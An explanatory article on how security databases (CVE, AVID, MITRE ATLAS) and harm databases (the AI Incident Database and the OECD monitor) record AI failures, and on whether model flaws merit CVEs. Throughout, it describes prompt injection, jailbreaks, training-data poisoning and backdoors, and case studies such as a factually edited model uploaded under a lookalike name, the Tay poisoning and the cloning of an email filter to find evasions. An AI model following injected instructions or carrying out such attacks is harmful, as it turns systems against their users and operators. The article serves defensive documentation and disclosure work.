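# How the security community records AI failures: vulnerabilities, attacks and incident databases

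## Vulnerabilities and incidents: two ways of recording a failure

An AI failure can enter the public record in two ways. Computer security specialists list faults that an attacker could exploit, so that someone can fix them before or soon after an attack. People who study the social effects of AI list events in which a system hurt somebody, or nearly did, whatever the cause. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques with case studies, belong to the security tradition. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, focus on harm. The two traditions use the word "incident" to mean different things.

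### The security vocabulary

*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on reporting attacks against AI, uses four terms from ordinary cybersecurity. A weakness is a type of fault that can lead to a security failure, whichever product it appears in. A vulnerability is a weakness in one particular system that an attacker could exploit. An attack occurs when someone carries out such a threat. A security incident is an event that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

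A buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, is a weakness. If version 3 of a hypothetical photo viewer has this fault, and a stranger can trigger it by sending a doctored picture, then version 3 has a vulnerability, even when nobody is sending one. Sending the picture is an attack, and if the viewer then runs the stranger's code, the computer's owner has a security incident. Because the definition of an incident includes the word "potentially", an attempt that the owner stops halfway can also count as one.

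Confidentiality means that information stays out of the hands of people with no right to it. Integrity means that the system and its information are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they want it. AI systems can lose all three:

- **Integrity.** In an evasion attack, someone alters the input so that the model gives a different output. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mention stop signs that image classifiers took for speed limit signs.
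- **Availability.** In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data and the model's performance drops. Bieringer and colleagues count this against availability once the model performs too badly to be of use, and against integrity before that.
- **Confidentiality.** In model stealing, someone copies a model without its owner's consent.

### How a software flaw gets its number

The security community's main public record is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains it with sponsorship from the US government. Its basic service is to give each disclosed vulnerability one identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

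The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is close to the definition above and covers one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is looser and covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

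A researcher who finds the overflow in the photo viewer reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope. Many CNAs are software suppliers. Others are national response teams, research groups or firms that run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The CNA whose scope fits best gets the first chance to assign an identifier, so a report about the viewer will usually go to the company that makes it.

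That gives suppliers much say over their own faults, and the rules only partly offset this. If the vulnerability is already public and the supplier refuses to assign an identifier, or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, the supervisor must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. If the vulnerability is still secret and the supplier denies that it exists, the researcher must use a dispute procedure.

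The CNA next decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. Behaviour with no security impact should not count. If the supplier accepts that a vulnerability exists, the CNA should agree, and if the CNA is unsure, it should lean towards assigning an identifier. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that a CNA can reserve an identifier while details are missing. The CNA can reject the entry later if the report turns out to be invalid. If a supplier disputes a vulnerability, the record can be tagged "disputed".

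Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier first so that it can work on a fix, and the two agree on a date to tell the public. The CVE Program lists this kind of embargo among the common elements of disclosure policies but requires no particular policy. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

Once a CNA has disclosed an identifier, it should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record has to name at least one product that the vulnerability affects or may affect. An earlier edition of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), also required the type of vulnerability, a prose description and a public reference. CNAs normally take the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion list of weaknesses. None of these fields concerns a victim, so a CVE record can be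 complete even if nobody has ever attacked the product.

A vulnerability's severity is rated separately, from 0 to 10, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Vectra AI's *CVE explained*, FIRST, an international forum of response teams, maintains the system. The score may come from the CNA or from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds scores and product details to CVE records. NIST used to try to do this for every record, but stopped in April 2026 because there were too many. It now prioritizes vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in critical software. AI is adding to the number of records, and the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is an attempt to cope with AI companies whose tools find vulnerabilities faster than the existing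 process can handle them.

### Recording harm instead

The AI Incident Database records events rather than vulnerabilities. In 2018 it was a spreadsheet whose entries had no name, according to a talk that Sean McGregor, who directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, gave at a NIST workshop in May 2026. His slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), list the terms considered and the reasons for rejecting all but "incidents". "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" left out intentional harms. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" were not "event-y". "Catastrophes", "misuse", "recalls" and "crashes" were too specific.

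The database's founders considered "vulnerability", the central term in security, but rejected it because it refers to a condition and they wanted to collect events. They chose "incident", which already had a technical meaning in security, and this caused much of the later confusion.

The choice also had a drawback. Two years after the public launch in November 2020, the database held more than 300 incidents, and submissions that did not qualify had piled up in the review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed two tiers. An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that has not yet occurred or been detected.

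The hardest case in the queue was Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors had at least nine reports about these systems and were holding them back until somebody documented a Palestinian whom the software had misidentified. They could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy and equal treatment, but someone could object that the guards would impose much the same harm without the software, and the entry might then fail the requirement that the harm depend on AI. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database without settling that argument. McGregor and colleagues also thought a company may be more willing to disclose a problem if doing so does not mean admitting to an incident.

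They modelled the split on CVE. In their reading, an exposure is an event, such as a web server leaking private data, and a vulnerability is the underlying risk, such as a known flaw in the server's software. This doesn't quite match how CVE works today, because under its rules the programme assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities, not to breaches. Still, they seem right to conclude that nobody should have to wait for a breach before fixing a vulnerability.

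In a post on the database's blog, McGregor and colleagues explain why three news headlines do not report incidents. The first concerns a Chinese AI "prosecutor", but the harm has not happened yet. The second is for an article on deepfakes and online relationships that lacks a specific example. The third reports that slight changes to street signs can completely fool machine learning algorithms, but "the vulnerability has yet to be exploited".

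For a security specialist, the street signs are close to a textbook example of a vulnerability. The weakness is known, researchers have shown that it can be exploited, and an attacker needs little more than access to a sign. The specialist would record it even though it has not caused a crash, and if anything would do so sooner, before one happens. Editors who focus on harm would not log it as an incident, because it has not made any car run a stop sign. Under the two-tier scheme, they would record it as an issue.

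Incident databases and CVE also count failures differently. A facial recognition system may misidentify thousands of people in the same way, and editors cannot write up each case. McGregor and colleagues therefore added the "variant", a further incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as one already on file. CVE doesn't need variants because it assigns one number to each vulnerability, however many people exploit it.

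### The OECD's incidents and hazards

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: harm to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

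"Use" here includes intentional misuse, so a fraud that someone commits with a properly working AI system is an incident. Development also counts, since training a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright and so do harm before anyone uses the model.

The two schemes classify near misses differently. Suppose a driverless car misreads a doctored sign and stops just short of a pedestrian. The AI Incident Database can log this as an incident, because its definition includes near harm. Perset and Aranda explicitly classify near misses as hazards. A security team would call it an incident regardless of the risk to the pedestrian, because someone had compromised the integrity of the car's vision system. A total of "AI incidents" across these sources would therefore combine different kinds of events.

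The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models apply the monitor's definitions to press coverage of AI, sorting it into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models classify each event from a summary and then check the individual articles. If two of three articles on an "incident" appear to describe a hazard, the label changes to hazard. Whether the monitor records an event as actual or potential harm therefore depends partly on how journalists wrote the story, and it does not record flaws that the press never mentions.

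### Hazard and vulnerability

A hazard in this sense is much like a vulnerability, and some researchers treat the two as the same. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common form for reporting AI flaws, defines both as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference it gives is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". It uses "flaw" as the broadest of the three terms, for any condition or behaviour that allows a safety, security or other policy to be violated. This is close to the second half of the CVE definition, but without the restriction to security.

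This is sensible for a shared reporting form, because someone who has just found something odd in a chatbot should not have to decide which field's terms to use before reporting it. But it blurs differences in what the words mean. The CVE definition of a vulnerability requires that someone could exploit the fault. A medical model that performs badly on patients from one region is a hazard and may injure people, even if nobody could exploit it. "Hazard" does not always mean a standing condition either, since the OECD's hazards include near misses, which are events.

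### Jailbreak, prompt injection, misuse

Three more terms come up when a failure involves a language model, and news stories often use them interchangeably. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the developer's restrictions are the target.

Prompt injection turns the system against its user or operator. Someone hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as though they came from a person it should obey. The user may be an innocent victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and also recognise a direct kind, in which the user supplies the hostile text.

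Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, whether or not the user bypasses a safeguard. A scammer who imitates a relative's voice with an unrestricted cloning tool is misusing it, even though no jailbreak is involved. Jailbreaking a model to test it and reporting the result to the developer is not misuse, because the tester does not intend harm.

Jailbreaks fit the three classic security properties badly. A chatbot that gives forbidden advice is still online and may have leaked no private data. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add a category of attacker's goal for generative AI, misuse enablement, which means getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. McGregor's talk also separates misuse from security, but treats them as overlapping where a system has guardrails.

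### Two questions

Most of the disagreement between these definitions comes down to two questions. Must harm have occurred? Must there be an attacker?

| Term | Must harm have occurred? | Must there be an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (CVE Program) | No | A possible one |
| Security incident (Bieringer and colleagues) | No, potential jeopardy is enough | Not in general; yes for AI security incidents |
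| Incident, AI Incident Database (McGregor and colleagues) | Harm or near harm, at least alleged | No |
| Issue, AI Incident Database (McGregor and colleagues) | No | No |
| AI incident, OECD (Perset and Aranda) | Yes | No |
| AI hazard, OECD (Perset and Aranda) | No, if harm is plausible | No |

The general definition of a security incident doesn't require an attacker. It covers a flooded server room, for example, because the flood jeopardises availability. For AI, Bieringer and colleagues narrow the term to incidents caused by attacks, including attacks that testers stage in an exercise, where nobody outside the test is harmed.

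## What AVID and MITRE ATLAS record, and what harm databases leave out

### AVID's wide idea of a vulnerability

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes the word "vulnerability" from security and applies it to failures that need no attacker. It began in 2022 and belongs to a US nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. In *Comments from AI Vulnerability Database on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Majumdar, Butters and Cattell describe it as an effort by volunteer engineers, hackers and researchers to build an open collection of the ways AI models and datasets can fail.

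AVID's founders wanted to connect three existing kinds of record. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar compares an AVID vulnerability to a CVE entry, and the project's classification scheme to ATLAS and to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer systems. AVID's documentation compares the database's structure to that of the AI Incident Database, which can group several press reports under one incident.

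AVID was also meant to add to both ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. According to AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, ATLAS covers deliberate attacks, while AVID includes unintentional failures too. The AI Incident Database covers failures of deployed systems, and AVID adds details that let someone reproduce a failure in a specific model or dataset. Its definition of an AI vulnerability is correspondingly broad, covering demographic bias, poor-quality datasets and models that react too strongly to small changes in their input, as well as faults that malicious people can exploit.

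AVID has two kinds of record, reports and vulnerabilities. A report describes one occurrence of a failure and gives the evidence for it. A vulnerability describes a recurring failure, which several reports can support.

AVID's *Database* page sorts reports into four types by how quantitative their evidence is. An issue is qualitative and based on one or a few samples, such as the January 2023 report that ChatGPT linked papers to the wrong authors. An advisory is also qualitative but draws on several incidents. A measurement includes data and a metric. A detection is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical. The AI Incident Database uses "issue" in a different sense.

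The classification scheme has three domains: security, ethics and performance. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version in which security covers things like data poisoning and model theft, and ethics covers bias, explainability and misinformation. Performance covers a varied group of concerns that includes accuracy, privacy and physical safety. A second view sorts the same failures by six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment, so that developers can see where a risk arises.

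The first vulnerability on AVID's list shows how far the database departs from CVE. In December 2022, AVID (2022) recorded that bert-base-uncased, a language model from Google, shows significant gender bias when it completes sentences. Two detections support the entry, one applying the HONEST metric to the model's completions and the other using the WinoBias dataset to measure stereotypes about professions. The entry's only risk domain is ethics.

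Few security teams would call this bias a vulnerability, because it can do harm without anyone exploiting it, and a CVE Numbering Authority would probably reject the report. But somebody about to build a hiring tool on this model would want to know about the bias first, and an incident database will contain little about it until the model has treated someone unfairly.

AVID's early list is even looser than its definitions. Many of its 40 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 are events that the editors took from ATLAS or the AI Incident Database. They include an Uber self-driving car killing a pedestrian in Arizona, a warehouse robot rupturing a can of bear spray, and a security robot ending up in a fountain. The cause of the fountain accident may well be a recurring failure, but the entry's title describes a single event.

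### The 2026 rebuild

When Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the site, they found the same 40 vulnerabilities and only 10 reports. Majumdar later announced, in *What's New in AVID*, a rebuilt database with 277 new reports and a narrower scope. It now covers general-purpose AI, which includes generative models, the tools for building on them, and the resulting applications and agents. The older records remain as legacy entries.

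The new reports come from several places:

- CVE records for AI software, including many for the AI agent OpenClaw
- results from automated testing tools such as garak, which probes language models for known kinds of failure
- jailbreak scans from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI
- failures that companies such as Wiz and Mindgard had reported

AVID published no new vulnerability records. Majumdar says this is because the community has "yet to zero in on a broadly agreed-upon definition" of an AI vulnerability, and that every submission will stay a report until it does.

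This is odd for a vulnerability database but defensible, because a report can preserve evidence without anyone having to decide what it shows. But nothing now groups reports of the same failure, which is the main function of a CVE identifier. A scan of one model, Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced 88 reports, one for each test. Their titles include the name of the test but not whether the model failed it. Report numbers had reached 709 by mid-March and later passed 1,100. That growth reflects how much testing people have submitted to AVID, not the number of distinct faults.

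The rebuild narrowed the range of systems covered but not the range of failures. In March 2026 AVID was still adding results from BBQ, a test of social bias. AVID (2026) also includes a flaw in a WordPress chatbot plugin that let any logged-in user change the plugin's OpenAI settings. The flaw is a missing permission check, an ordinary web software fault, and the stated reason for including it is that people use the plugin to deploy AI. AVID classifies the record as an advisory, which it defines as based on multiple incidents, although a CVE record doesn't require any.

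AVID also no longer requires its own categories. Its *Taxonomy Library* now offers them alongside others, and users can sort the same reports by CVSS score, ATLAS technique or a scheme of their own. A security team and a policy team can therefore use the same reports without first agreeing on what counts as a vulnerability.

### How ATLAS retells an attack

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) focuses on the attacker. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining access to a system or stealing data from it. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a mitigation is a defence against a technique. Version 2026.07 of the catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), lists 16 tactics.

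ATLAS grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, depending on the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest grade, "feasible", as shown to work in a research or academic setting. A defender with limited time can use these grades, which CVE lacks, to decide which techniques to deal with first.

The case studies are divided into steps, each with a short description, a tactic, a technique and a pointer to any step it leads to. In one case study, researchers altered an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They ran a standard benchmark, and the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name very close to the original's. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the researchers disclosed the exercise.

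The last two steps come under the tactic "impact", and both are hypothetical. Users "may lose trust" in the application, and then in the original model's creators or in AI generally. Another case study, about Microsoft's Copilot assistant, ends with financial loss if the victim makes a fraudulent transfer. A harm database could not log either case as an incident on these facts, because nobody lost trust or money. This hardly matters for ATLAS, because defenders want to know whether the chain of steps works.

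MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as drawing on real attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams, which are testers who play the attacker. One of the real attacks, against a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, led to losses of over $77 million.

Another attack exploited Ray, software for running AI workloads across many machines. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that one part of Ray didn't check whether users had permission to run jobs. Security scans left out the missing check because of an ongoing dispute over whether it was a feature or a vulnerability. Over seven months, unknown attackers exploited the gap to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion. This is a good reason to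 record a suspicious condition before everyone agrees that it is a fault.

ATLAS is much smaller than the harm databases. MITRE (2021) counted 15 case studies in October 2021, and there were 33 by September 2025. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, by the count that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits Secure AI, a joint project with industry, with more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about language models and agents. ATLAS now has monthly releases.

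The numbers aren't really comparable, though. The *Case Studies Page* of ATLAS's predecessor explains that its compilers chose attacks to cover a range of methods, attackers and kinds of system. A collection like that is useful for learning what can happen, but not how often.

### Incidents that stay private

A company that has just been attacked may also prefer not to publish a case study about it. To address this, MITRE (2024) launched a separate scheme, AI Incident Sharing, with more than 15 companies. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community, whose members receive anonymised data about incidents in working AI systems.

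Colter and colleagues want information from each incident about the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident, which is close to what a security team would ask for. They based the format on STIX, a standard for exchanging information about threats, so that companies can combine the data with what they already collect.

The scheme accepts "attacks or accidents", so it covers a wider range of incidents than the ATLAS case studies, including those without an attacker. However, far fewer people can read its reports. MITRE compares the scheme to both CVE and its aviation safety database, but CVE is a public list and this is not. Restricted circulation probably brings in incidents that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. It also prevents outsiders from checking the reports, and people harmed by an incident may never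 learn that it was recorded.

Since then, MITRE has also tried to publish information faster. Cunningham and Dotter describe the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a type of report that analyses a major event and gives defenders advice soon after it happens.

### The Tay chatbot in both kinds of record

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. The AI Incident Database covers the event as *Incident 6*, and ATLAS covers it in a case study called "Tay Poisoning". PromptRiskDB, a third-party site, reproduces the text of the case study.

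| Fact | AI Incident Database | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Microsoft and Tay, as alleged developer and deployer | Users who coordinated to deface the bot |
| Who suffered | Twitter users | "Innocent users", mentioned in the last step |
| How it happened | Twitter users' input appears as the data source, without a mechanism | Users exploited a feedback loop and a command that made Tay repeat their words, which skewed its data |
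| Kind of harm | Exposure to toxic content | No category of social harm; the last step describes what Tay learned to say |
| Intent | "Unintentional" | Deliberate |
| Further material | 28 reports, including Microsoft's apology | Defences against the methods used |

The most striking disagreement is about intent. An automated classifier labelled the incident "unintentional" and named AI as the main cause. The label is fair from Microsoft's side, since the company did not mean Tay to post abuse. But a researcher who filtered the AI Incident Database on this field to find malicious acts would miss one of the best-known attacks on a chatbot. Several of the linked headlines blame "trolls", but the attackers don't appear in the summary or in the fields that a computer can sort.

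This is partly because editors have limited time. Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors of the AI Incident Database reliably fill in its core fields, such as the date, the deployer, the system and the people harmed. Attacker intent is part of the optional classifications, which editors fill in inconsistently.

ATLAS has the opposite bias. Its steps treat Tay as the target and read as if the trolls alone caused the failure. Someone could equally say that Microsoft caused it by letting strangers teach a public chatbot, and some of the 28 reports blame the design. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat will learn more from ATLAS, while the incident entry is better for anyone asking who was exposed to the abuse and how the company responded.

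AVID also lists Tay as a legacy vulnerability. The original bot had been offline for years when AVID added the entry, so there was no system left to fix.

### Fields for the attacker

A harm-centred form can leave out details of any attack, as it did with Tay's attackers. The OECD's monitor has a July 2026 entry, *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026*, about hackers who used AI to find and exploit software flaws. The monitor classes it as an incident because the breaches did actual harm. The entry's summary names one victim, Hugging Face, but none of the flaws.

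The OECD has also proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents, and people working on standards are building on it. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its incident monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, plus some others they thought essential. That left 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

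Bieringer and colleagues object that none of the 29 fields focuses on the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. This is unsurprising given how Perset and colleagues chose the fields. None of their four sources came from the security community, so a field that only security people use was unlikely to appear in three of them. Three criteria do cover other information, according to *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A careful reporter could describe an attack there, but readers couldn't count on every report to include this.

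The gap matters most when someone has to decide what to make public, because a form that covers only the harm doesn't show how widely the flaw is known. If attackers already know about it, publishing it mainly helps defenders, but if hardly anyone knows, it may be better to tell only the people who can fix it.

A post on the OECD's AI site, *When it comes to AI incidents*, gives the example of people who alter their faces so that a home security camera doesn't detect them. How often this happens again depends on how easy the trick is, how many people know it, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its components. The OECD format doesn't cover any of these factors.

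The post, whose writers also worked on the position paper with Bieringer, proposes two remedies. The OECD could explicitly exclude security incidents and leave them to another process. Or it could add fields, such as the type of vulnerability, that reporters must complete only for security incidents. The post describes the second option as a better fit with the format's flexibility and the international agreement behind it.

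The second remedy also seems better because setting security reports aside requires someone to know at the outset that an attack took place, and often nobody does. If a chatbot suddenly starts producing abuse, the cause may be a bad update or an attack by its users. The paper acknowledges this and says that, even if the two processes stay separate, there must be a clear way to move a report from "AI safety incident" to "AI security incident". Conditional fields would let the reporter add the remaining details once someone discovered the attack.

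Their premise that all security incidents are harm events is weaker, because the definition in their own position paper also covers an attack that a company stops in time. Adding fields to a form for reporting actual harm would not capture such an attack, though the OECD's hazard category might.

The post also warns against the opposite mistake. Security professionals who demand detailed documentation of an attack for a human rights or robotics case risk obscuring what matters in it. In one of the post's examples, a traffic camera in the UK misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. There was no attacker, so a form full of blank fields about threat actors would only distract from the useful questions of how the camera made the error, why nobody caught it before the fine went out, and how the person could contest it.

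## Can a flaw in an AI model be disclosed like a software vulnerability?

Security specialists disagree about whether an AI model can have a CVE of its own. Someone who finds an exploitable flaw in a model might expect to report it through CVE, which already has identifiers, a disclosure routine and a large audience. The chipmaker NVIDIA, whose team tests AI systems by attacking them, thinks that in most cases a model should not have its own CVE.

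### NVIDIA's argument

The argument in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from 2025, has four steps:

1. A CVE identifies a discrete, fixable weakness that breaks a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. A model that someone manipulates is still computing as designed. It turns inputs into outputs using its weights, the numbers it learned in training.
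3. The same attacks work on nearly all models, so an identifier for one model would only repeat that models are open to known kinds of attack.
4. The identifier therefore belongs to the software around the model, where someone can fix something.

NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input and works out secret data one bit at a time from the responses. The fault is in the website, which passed the commands on unfiltered, and not in the database, which works as it should.

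NVIDIA attributes most attacks on models to flaws in the surrounding system rather than in the model itself. If someone copies a model by querying it, the application allowed too many queries or gave overly detailed answers. If a model repeats private training data, the surrounding system needed better protection, such as query monitoring. If a jailbreak or doctored image works, the application failed to detect the hostile input. If malicious code runs when someone loads a model, the fault is in the file format or the loading software.

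The one exception is deliberate poisoning. An attacker who tampers with the training data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE, because the poisoned weights are a specific object that people can identify and avoid, though it would often prefer to check where data and models come from. The exception seems to apply equally to models altered after training, such as the one in ATLAS that was edited to say Yuri Gagarin had been on the moon, because their weights can be identified and avoided in the same way.

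### What the CVE rules require

The 2024 edition of the CVE Program's rules does not require a vulnerability to be fixable. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and the rules use the phrase "Independently Fixable" only to determine whether two problems need one identifier or two. CNAs also may not decide whether to assign an identifier based only on the type of technology, and the rules list AI as an example. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop describe cloud, AI and any other technology as open to identifiers.

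The fact that a model computes as designed doesn't rule out a vulnerability either. The same rules allow CNAs to treat an old cryptographic algorithm as vulnerable once faster computers have made it insecure, although it still computes what its designers specified. Insecure default settings, which are also by design, should count too. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition leaves out the looser second half, which covers behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy. A developer who doesn't want a model to reveal private training data has such a policy, at least implicitly, and an attacker who extracts the data has violated it.

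A stronger objection is that the same attacks work on nearly all models. If slightly altered images can fool every image classifier, that fact belongs in a list of weaknesses such as CWE, since repeating it in a separate CVE for each classifier would help nobody. But how general a flaw is depends on how precisely someone describes it. Nearly all language models can leak some training data, though they may not all leak it in response to one particular string. If one release does and the next does not, users of the first can replace it.

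When several products contain the same vulnerable code, the CVE rules assign one identifier for all of them. An open model that hundreds of applications use looks much like a shared software library, but NVIDIA's approach would leave each application's supplier to record the inherited flaw separately, or not at all. The comparison has limits because, as Bieringer and colleagues point out, models are more versatile than libraries. Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but fairly harmless in a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. This seems a good reason to rate severity per application, but a weaker reason not to give the flaw an identifier.

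### Two flaws that did get a CVE

GPT Academic is an open-source tool for academic work with language models. One of its plugins ran code written by the model on the application's server without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage untrusted code can do. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-10954* (2025), a record on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker could therefore take control of the server by putting malicious code into a prompt. The flaw's severity score is 8.8, which is high.

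This case fits NVIDIA's argument. The CVE Program's official record is titled *Prompt Injection Leading to RCE in binary-husky/gpt_academic Plugin `manim`* (2025) ("RCE" is remote code execution), but INCIBE lists the weakness as code injection, a long-familiar type. Sandboxing the code would remove the danger without any change to the model, while a model that resisted more prompt injections would still leave the server exposed to any that succeeded.

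Some weaknesses involve both the application and the model. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the weakness type for prompt injection, covers products that build prompts from data outsiders can control, which places the weakness in the application. But its explanation for the weakness is that the model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

CVE-2019-20634 is a harder case. Proofpoint's machine-learning email filter put its scores in the headers of the emails it filtered. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and studied the copy to learn what kind of email the real filter would let through. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity at only 3.7 and lists no weakness type. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) offers customers mitigations and explains that this engine commonly works alongside another scoring service.

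NVIDIA could accept this CVE, since the affected product is the whole filter and Proofpoint could stop revealing the scores. Hiding the scores would make the model harder to copy, but it would not make the filter better at recognising a carefully written malicious email. The evasion might not qualify for a CVE today, because under the 2024 rules getting past a detector should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern. The leaked scores would be more likely to qualify. The existing entry stands because rule changes aren't retroactive.

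It has also proved useful in a way that NVIDIA's argument doesn't address. NIST's entry links to an ATLAS case study of the same episode, and AVID lists it as a vulnerability under the same CVE number, so readers can see that all three records describe one discovery. A CVE identifier is meant to make this possible, and it works even if people disagree about whether the fault lay in the model.

### What the CVE Program and AI companies do

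The CVE Program has an AI working group, which grew out of informal meetings in 2024. That December, a board member urged it to set limits soon, warning that outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVEs for AI, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). The group surveyed people on which AI flaws should get an identifier, and in January 2025 the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed".

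By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) mention two of the playbook's subjects, prompt injection and faults in how software loads saved models. The group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, though it allows for exceptions. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the programme does not appear to have released a final version. In the meantime, each CNA has to interpret the general rules for itself.

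OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and takes a narrow view of which flaws qualify for a CVE. The policy OpenAI (2025) published in November excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, and directs people who find them to separate safety channels. It still calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities", so the dispute is not really about the word "vulnerability". OpenAI will generally assign identifiers for faults in software it distributes, but not for those on its servers. Since people mostly use its leading models through those servers, even a model flaw that leaked private data would usually get no CVE from OpenAI.

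There is a case for OpenAI not assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in systems it hosts, because users can't install a fix on its servers. But Microsoft and Google have chosen differently, and both have schemes for publishing CVEs about cloud faults that require no action from customers. OpenAI's decision is also not final for a flaw that is already public, because the CVE rules let a supervising organisation overrule a supplier that has announced in advance that it won't assign identifiers.

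To find out what other companies accept, Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, took 264 companies from the market researcher Gartner's lists of AI products and looked for their disclosure policies on company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines. They found none for 96 companies, or 36%. Only 48 companies, or 18%, explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The researchers then coded what those policies covered:

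| Type of flaw | Treated as in scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of traditional security objectives | 90% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

These percentages cover only the minority of companies that discuss AI flaws, so they make the industry look more open than it is. Overall, Piao and colleagues classed 46 companies as proactive, 115 as silent on AI and 103 as restrictive, a group that includes those with no reporting channel. They also compared the policies with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database and 359 research papers. The policies lagged behind both, and most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, which the policies often exclude.

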